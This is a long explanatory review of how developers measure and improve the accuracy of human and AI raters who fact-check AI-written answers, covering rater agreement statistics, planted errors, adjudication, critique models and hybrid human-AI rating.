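Omissions are a bigger problem for health advice. A claim-by-claim check covers only what the answer says, so an answer that describes a drug correctly but leaves out a dangerous interaction can score 100%. *VetScore* acknowledges that its method doesn't cover omissions. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. The Overviews also earned 21.6% of the points for completeness, although the criteria were written for longer answers.

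Raters need a list of what a good answer should contain in order to find omissions. The physicians' criteria provided one and also named specific errors to avoid. A general check found no incorrect information in 93.4% of the Overviews. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim, including some that had passed the general check. An expert has to spend time writing such a list, but a developer can reuse it for every model that answers the same question.

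### What checking costs

Worledge and colleagues measured how the style of an answer affects the time needed to check it. They produced several versions of the answers to 480 questions. One version consisted mostly of direct quotations, another paraphrased them, a third condensed them and drew conclusions from them, and a fourth also added information. They also tested Google's Gemini and a system that found citations for GPT-4's answers after they were written. Crowdworkers saw one sentence at a time, with the cited passages highlighted beside it, and were timed as they decided whether the citations supported everything in the sentence.

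Paraphrasing alone made sentences take over 40% longer to check than quotations, and the slowest sentences took up to three times as long. The pattern was similar among fully supported sentences, so errors were not the main reason. A person checking a quotation only has to make sure that the context hasn't changed its meaning, while checking a paraphrase also requires comparing the wording.

A quotation can still mislead when taken out of context. One answer about lithium batteries quoted the sentence "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production." In the answer, "these uses" seemed to mean a method of isolating the metal, but in the source the phrase referred to a list of products, including glass, grease and batteries.

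People found the smoother versions more useful, but the style they liked best was also the slowest to verify. The condensed answers had far fewer words than the quoted ones but took about as long or longer to check in full. A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by showing users the smooth answer and giving raters the quotations behind it.

The timings leave out sentences without citations, which were very common in some products. In August and September 2024, only 15.0% of the sentences in Gemini's answers had citations that fully supported them, and most of the others had no citation. A rater can spot a missing citation at once, but then has to find a source for the claim.

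These experiments also made checking easier than usual, because the relevant passage was already highlighted. In Liu and colleagues' audit, crowdworkers had to find the evidence on the cited pages. They took about four minutes per answer, including time to rate its fluency and usefulness, which is longer than the three minutes some of Google's raters had. They earned $1 per answer, far less than the $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Newer answers can take much longer to check. The Overviews with citations in Agnoli and colleagues' audit cited 8.5 pages on average, so at Illingworth's two minutes per check, consulting each page once would take 17 minutes.

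## Measuring and improving the reliability of accuracy ratings

Developers who pay for careful checking still need to know whether the raters' verdicts are right. To check, they compare each verdict with the same rater's earlier verdicts, other raters' verdicts, or answers they already know.

### How developers test raters

One simple test of reliability is to give raters the same item twice. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts checked claims in long AI-written research reports, then judged the claims again about a month later and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. They could also see AI-written arguments for each verdict, which may have helped them stay consistent. A changed verdict means the rater was wrong once, but this test can't detect when a rater believes the same false claim both times.

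Attention checks are items with an obvious fault. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel blurbs that a language model had written from longer descriptions. One check was a blurb that described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but passing them is little evidence that a rater would notice a subtler error, such as a wrong date.

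A harder test compares raters' verdicts with gold labels, which are the verdicts a developer treats as correct. Experts usually supply these labels, but they also make mistakes. Planting an error in a sentence avoids much of this problem, because the person who altered the sentence knows what is wrong with it.

Huang and colleagues gave PhD students claims to check from reports on questions in the students' own specialties. About a quarter of the claims were planted, and most of those were false. The errors imitated real ones, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or citing the wrong source.

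The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 planted items correctly, although they reported high confidence and had to pass the hidden test to receive full pay. Since 120 of the items were false, the experts must have missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many true items they judged correctly. When the researchers later revealed the items and how they had made them, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

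A single accuracy figure can be misleading, because a rater who rejected every planted item would have scored 84%. Developers therefore need to count missed errors and false alarms separately. Results on planted errors also predict a rater's everyday work well only if those errors resemble the ones models really make.

### Measuring agreement

Planting errors takes work, so many studies report only how often raters agree. Suppose two raters each check 100 answers:

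| | Rater B passes | Rater B flags an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A flags an error | 5 | 2 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

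(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is raw agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The two statistics differ in how they calculate *e*.

Cohen's kappa calculates *e*, the agreement expected by chance, from how often each rater gives each verdict. Each rater passes 93% of the answers and flags 7%, so *e* is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. For two verdicts, AC1 instead calculates *e* as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of answers passed. Here *e* is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

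The gap appears because errors are rare. As one verdict becomes more common, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0. If the raters had both passed 45 answers, both flagged 45 and disagreed on the other ten, each flagging five, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80.

The same thing happens with real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 medical trials as randomising either individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. All three evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials, so the average pair agreed on about 89%. Kappa was 0.04, but AC1 was 0.88.

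Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 for this reason, but it can overstate the reliability of raters who are looking for rare errors. If both raters in the example had flagged seven answers at random, they would have agreed on about 87 of the 100. Kappa would be zero, but AC1 would still be about 0.85, not far below the actual raters' 0.89. The actual raters agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them flagged, and their low kappa correctly reflects this. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate all these figures.

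Verbal labels add to the confusion. On a common scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.23 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1. Doing so would rate the same two raters' agreement as "almost perfect" instead of "fair".

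### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Developers often collect three verdicts and take the majority. If each rater misses an error with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority misses it with probability

3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³

When *m* is 30%, this comes to 21.6%. Five raters would bring it down to about 16%.

Voting helps because different people miss different errors. If each rater misses 30% of errors and the same polished wording fools all three, the majority also misses 30%. Voting can even make things worse. If half the errors are obvious and everyone catches them, but each rater independently misses 60% of the subtle ones, each rater still misses 30% overall, while a majority of three misses 32.4%. This happens because raters miss subtle errors more often than they catch them.

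A developer could instead reject an answer if any of the three raters flags it. In the same example, only 10.8% of errors would get through, but more correct answers would be rejected. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, the three together will flag about 14% of them.

Raters of AI answers probably share some mistakes, since groups of people respond to the same signs of fluency and confidence. They can also influence one another. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that a second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. They did not measure how often this happened.

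People agree less when they have to say where an error is. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study, two crowdworkers marked errors in each of 496 hotel blurbs, and the researchers scored the overlap between their markings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.28 for blurbs based on shorter descriptions and 0.34 for those based on longer ones. It fell to 0.11 and 0.20 when markings counted as overlapping only if both workers named the same type of error.

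Domain experts at the hotel-search company trivago, where the study took place, examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. Such false markings were more common with the longer descriptions, where the workers' markings also overlapped more, so workers may sometimes have agreed on errors that did not exist. These figures probably understate what careful people can do, because so few workers passed the attention checks.

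Raters can also give the same score for different reasons, and an agreement statistic would count this as perfect agreement. In *Plausibility as Failure*, the chatbot LeChat answered that no law banned AI in public schools, and three evaluators gave the answer the same score. One thought it was out of date, another incomplete, and the third off topic.

### Tired raters and rare errors

The same study examined whether evaluators become less careful as the work goes on. The three evaluators, all members of the six-person research team, judged four chatbots' answers to ten questions in the first round, seven in the second and six in the third. They tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality. Some questions in the last round concerned things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then speculated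 about what had changed, and none of the evaluators reported the speculation.

The evaluators and the two analysts who reviewed their work described an overwhelming mental load. The researchers concluded that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. This is plausible, but the questions and the rating form also changed from round to round, and nobody measured fatigue. The study had only three evaluators, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Huang and colleagues saw attention fade after the first several claims in a report, but this was also only an observation, made during their pilot.

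The evidence that people overlook things they rarely encounter is much firmer, though it comes from searching pictures. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets became rare. If reading works the same way, raters will miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become less common.

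Planted targets can reduce the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

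Planted errors might therefore keep raters alert as well as test them, but planting wrong dates may do little to help them notice exaggerated causal claims. The method also has limits in visual search, its own field. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, planting cases worked no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that short periods with frequent targets increased false alarms.

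### Remedies that researchers have tested

In Wu and Aji's experiment, asking crowdworkers a separate question about accuracy barely helped them judge it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also answered separate questions, but still confused correctness with depth or with how up to date an answer was.

Paying for correct answers had a modest benefit in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. Schmidtová and colleagues paid a base rate of £8 an hour and offered another £4.60 an hour to workers who passed the attention checks, but about three quarters still failed. Their study had no comparison group without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus helped. Developers can pay for correctness only on items with a known answer, so raters must not be able to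 tell which items those are.

The evidence that expertise improves accuracy ratings is mixed. Wu and Aji's better-educated judges penalised major errors far more than crowdworkers did, but they weren't specialists in the subjects, so they may just have been more careful. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, a PhD-level annotator who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about how such models retrieve documents. This suggests that a rater's specialty has to match the topic very closely, though the researchers did not run a controlled comparison. Even closely matched experts missed many of the planted errors. Experience may not be enough to catch rare errors either, since security professionals also missed rare fake IDs in *When experience does not promote expertise*.

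Adjudication means that someone settles the cases on which raters disagree. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), at least two people compared each model's answer with a reference answer, and another person decided when they disagreed. This arrangement is common, but Yan and colleagues did not test how much the extra person improved the verdicts.

Huang and colleagues tested a form of adjudication. After giving their first verdicts, the experts saw an AI system's verdict and evidence for each claim where it disagreed with them, and decided which case was stronger. Over three rounds with increasingly capable systems, the experts' accuracy on the planted items rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. The study couldn't rule this out because it had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without the AI's evidence.

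Settling every disagreement may not be necessary. When the researchers replayed the data and settled a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%. With only a quarter settled, it reached 76.2%.

An adjudicator never sees an error that both raters accepted. If two raters each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% of errors are missed by both. In the earlier example, where all the misses are among the subtle half of the errors, 18% are missed by both. Sending the adjudicator some of the answers that both raters passed would show how many errors they both miss.

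### Remedies that rest mainly on custom

Asking raters to check the facts before they state a preference makes sense, because a favourable first impression may bias the check. The support is indirect and comes from Ye and colleagues' finding about judging truth on first reading, and Hosking and colleagues' finding that people who look for errors seem to give them more weight. Neither finding comes from comparing raters who checked first with raters who chose first.

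Raters need more time when they have to open a document, and the deadlines some contractors faced left almost no time for that. But there is little evidence on how much each extra minute improves accuracy. Huang and colleagues' project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, and the experts' first verdicts on the planted items were still often wrong. Becker and colleagues note that in visual search, people still tend to miss rare targets even when they are made to wait before answering.

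An "unable to verify" option keeps raters' guesses from being mistaken for findings. Huang and colleagues let experts call a claim "inconclusive" if the evidence was missing or conflicting, but did not test whether this made the other verdicts more accurate. People may rarely use such an option, since those who could see an AI's answer in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments hardly ever said "I don't know".

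Payment can discourage raters from answering "unable to verify." If they earn a bonus for a correct verdict and lose nothing for a wrong one, they earn more by always guessing, just as a language model scores higher by guessing on a test that deducts nothing for errors. The developer could deduct something for wrong verdicts, or pay raters for recording where they searched.

### The Cheems procedure

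Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe in *CHEEMS* how a company can combine many of these measures. They built a test for Chinese reward models from the judgements of 29 professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees. Each annotator compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, which allows about 12 minutes per set. Annotators could use any tools to check facts, and the company assigned them questions according to their expertise and past performance.

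Annotators first gave each answer a single score from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They then compared answers with equal scores by overall preference, ranked all the answers and checked the ranking against the scores. They also highlighted the faulty passages, which could show which claim was wrong. The score alone could not, because an answer might get a 3 for a factual error or for being hard to use.

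Two annotators judged each question independently and had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the case and settled it using the written guidelines rather than personal opinion. They passed serious disagreements to the teams managing the data and finally to the developers.

More experienced staff then reviewed 30% of the work, and another team reviewed 30% before the researchers validated the results. If both teams drew their samples at random from all the work, neither team reviewed about 49% of it. The reviewers could see the original verdicts because there were too few reviewers to judge everything afresh. Seeing the verdicts may have encouraged them to agree, although a later team could overturn what they had approved.

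Each question had five answers, which different annotators compared in overlapping sets of three. Their choices could form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An algorithm treated the answers in such a circle as equal in quality and ranked the rest around them. The final ranking conflicted with about 20% of the original judgements on questions from public datasets and about 22% on instructions from real users. The algorithm makes the ranking consistent, but it doesn't show whether a conflict came from a difference in taste or from a factual error that one annotator missed.

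Wen, Lou and colleagues say the company refined this process over more than six months of practical use. They do not report how many mistakes each stage caught or compare the full process with a simpler one, so their account is a detailed example of good practice but does not show how well the process works. To check reviewers' work, the company regularly adds items with known answers. The teams establish those answers by agreeing on them, so if every team missed the same error, the "known" answer would be wrong.

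## Using AI to help raters check, or to replace them

Careful checking takes people a long time, and even experts miss errors. A language model can search and read much faster. Developers can use one as an assistant that gives raters evidence or advice but leaves the verdict to them, or as a judge that gives the verdict itself.

AI assistance can save raters a lot of time. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, built a tool that split ChatGPT's answers into atomic claims and usually found five pieces of evidence for each. Annotators took about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer without the tool, and 15 to 30 minutes to check answers of 50 to 150 words with it. The annotators were students and academics who knew how to check facts, but they still had to search by hand for a third of the 661 claims because the tool's evidence was inconclusive.

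### Evidence or explanations

An AI assistant can show a rater the evidence it found or give its own conclusion. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group had no help, another saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same passages, with a verdict on whether the claim was true.

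People judged 73% of claims correctly with passages, 74% with explanations, and 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But these averages combine very different results for the claims GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong.

| Help given | Correct when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
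| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better overall by copying all of them. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Noticing contradictions also helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

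Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept a wrong verdict, but also less likely to accept a right one. GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim. For example, its argument that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins repeated the false ranking (he was fifth). Adding passages to the explanation removed the time saving, and people still accepted most of the wrong verdicts. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in the table mean little.

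At these rates, raters reach more correct verdicts with explanations than with passages if the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time, which a current model might easily manage. But the gain comes from claims the assistant gets right, and raters would still be worse at catching its mistakes than they would be with passages. If the assistant resembles the model in training, those may be the mistakes raters most need to catch.

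Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger comparison at Google DeepMind, using sentences from Gemini's answers. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none. The main results come from 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

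Unaided raters judged these sentences correctly 69.3% of the time. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations reliably improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. The gain came from sentences the assistant had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, raters with this help did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

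Both studies support showing raters the evidence without the verdict. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study were guaranteed to match the web pages, so raters did not have to worry about invented excerpts. The researchers also tried showing two opposing arguments, but this made no clear difference, perhaps because it doubled the text and people ignored it.

The benefit of evidence disappeared as the raters gained experience. By a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

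Whether raters judge an answer before or after seeing an AI system's verdict may also matter. Huang and colleagues' experts became much more accurate after seeing an AI system's verdicts, but they had already given their own. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when asked to decide before seeing it. No experiment has yet compared the two orders for raters checking long AI answers.

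### Critiques and false alarms

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that labellers reported more faults in about the same time when they saw a model's critiques, which are written comments that point out faults in an answer. The number of model critiques they adopted was about the same as the number of faults they had found without help, and they edited only 15.3% of these critiques. Most of the additional faults were minor. Complaints about missing content increased the most, while complaints about accuracy increased only modestly.

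OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. The researchers could then score a critique by whether it mentioned the added bug, which is easier than deciding whether an obscure complaint is justified.

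CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and made trivial complaints much more often than the contractors. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

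McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. They could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Raters may reward a faulty answer if a bug is missed, or penalise a correct one if they believe a false alarm. Checking a false alarm also takes time, even if the rater ends up rejecting it.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

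These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, and a critique can influence the person who reads it. The second person found no serious problem in about three quarters of the flagged answers. Still, a critic can help choose which approved answers to check again, including those that every rater accepted.

OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. A newer code reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and the version using GPT-5.1-Codex caught more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 did. A history article can't be run like code, so it is unclear how much of this progress will carry over to checking factual claims.

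### Highlighting or hiding doubtful claims

An assistant can also change how the answer looks. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 fellow IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the atomic claims were false. Some participants saw the original text. Others saw it with the false claims highlighted, the true claims highlighted, the false claims removed and the gaps marked, or the false claims made vaguer. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

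Participants trusted the AI more when the false claims were missing or vague, rating it 3.87 out of 5 each time, compared with 3.2 to 3.3 for the other versions. They also judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check. They were right 90% of the time with the vague version and 86% with the shortened one, but only 66% when the false claims were highlighted. People who saw the plain original were right 78% of the time, which was not reliably different from any other group's accuracy.

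The additional trust was justified because the altered biographies were more accurate. But Do and Geyer used human annotators' labels to decide what to hide, and a working product would have to rely on estimates. It would hide some true claims and leave some false ones, and readers might trust the result just as much.

Hiding false claims may suit readers, but raters need to see them. A rater who saw only the cleaned-up biography might score it highly, and a developer who used that score for the original would be rewarding the errors that the software had removed.

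### Letting a model give the verdict

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes SAFE, an early system for replacing human fact-checkers. A language model splits an answer into atomic claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. It then runs Google searches on each relevant claim and judges whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with crowdworkers 72% of the time. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76.

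The crowdworkers had judged the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the wider web. SAFE may therefore have been judged right in some disagreements because it had better access to evidence. The recheck also covered only claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed, so it doesn't measure how accurate either was overall.

Other early results were less favourable. On the claims in *Factcheck-Bench*, the best automatic checker identified false claims with an F1 score of 0.63. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that are false) and recall (the share of false claims that the checker flags).

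In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scores fall as an answer gets less accurate. For each of 100 questions with known answers, they had a model write five versions of the answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its details wrong. All the versions were meant to be equally fluent. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version moved the Declaration to 5 August 1776, and the last said that the colonies had thrown off Spanish rule.

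Some of the scoring systems gave a language model the correct answer and prompted it for one overall verdict. Others split the text into claims and compared each with the correct answer. A perfect system's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of error. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74 for the single-verdict systems and from −0.82 to −0.87 for the claim-by-claim systems.

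The fairest comparison is between two systems that both used Llama 3.3. The correlation was −0.74 when Llama gave the verdict, and −0.83 when Llama only split the text into claims and a small classifier compared them. The test slightly favours counting claims, because each successive version changed roughly the same number of additional details. A judge could reasonably give a very low score after the first serious error and then have little room to lower it further. But that doesn't fully explain why the claim-by-claim system also ranked the five versions more accurately.

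The paper dates from September 2026, but its experiments are unchanged from a 2025 version and used models that are now old. It supports splitting answers into claims, but doesn't show how accurate today's best models are as judges. The systems were also given the correct answer, which a rater checking a new question rarely has.

A newer test shows how much harder the task is without a reference. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, swapped words and numbers in Japanese newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the errors without looking anything up. When it marked a word, it was right 78.7% of the time, but it found only 38.8% of the wrong words, for a word-level F1 score of 52%. It did best on errors that could be detected from the surrounding text, and fairly well on wrong units or misplaced digits, such as a record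 body weight of 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms.

GPT-5.4 scored only 16.9% on 147 errors for which the newspaper had published corrections. These errors were probably unusually hard to catch, because the writer and editors had already missed them. They also included mistakes that language models seldom make, such as choosing the wrong Japanese character for a name. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors GPT-5.4 would miss in AI answers, especially if it could use a search engine. But it is a good reason not to assume that a text is correct because a model finds no errors in it.

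### Whether LLM judges fall for style

In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, GPT-4 shared the crowdworkers' bias toward long answers, but asking it to judge only accuracy largely corrected this.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer judges may have different weaknesses. Gharsallah and colleagues tried to keep style constant, so their test shows that judges can follow changes in accuracy when nothing else changes, but not how they respond when the wrong answer is better written. A developer can test this by giving a judge pairs in which the right answer is plain and the wrong one is polished.

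Some cues that mislead people can have less effect on AI judges. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. The researchers varied only the authorship label on each comment.

People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, but 3.35 when a label said that a person had written them. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed with the label. But people were better than the models at telling good arguments from bad when they saw no label, rating sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude and 1.2 for Gemini. Hiding an answer's author from human raters could therefore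 help more than replacing them, although this experiment tested reasoning and not knowledge of facts.

### Combining people and models

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. A model reviewing its own answer may miss the same errors, because the mistaken belief that produced an error can also lead the model to approve it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce outputs with a certain property and then to judge whether the outputs had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes from a physician-validated set. With only ten models, this is weak evidence about the cause, but it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as confirmation.

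Jain and colleagues tried a way to use people where the model is weakest. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The share of usable runs that gave this verdict served as its confidence. If the confidence was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several human raters. The gain in accuracy over using the AI alone is

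gain = *r* × (*h* − *a*)

Here *r* is the share of sentences sent to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those sentences. People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so accuracy on the full set rose by about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The human majority vote alone scored 80.6% on the full set, so people improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall.

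When the raters could also see search results and quotations, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, practised raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without any help. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the method might be slightly less accurate on new sentences.

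The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. If it makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, its confidence is 100% and no person checks the sentence. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident enough to keep its verdict on about 125 of them, so even perfect human raters would have raised the combined accuracy to only about 93.5%. Some of the 125 may be errors in the gold labels, which also came from human raters. A developer could find out by having careful raters recheck a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.
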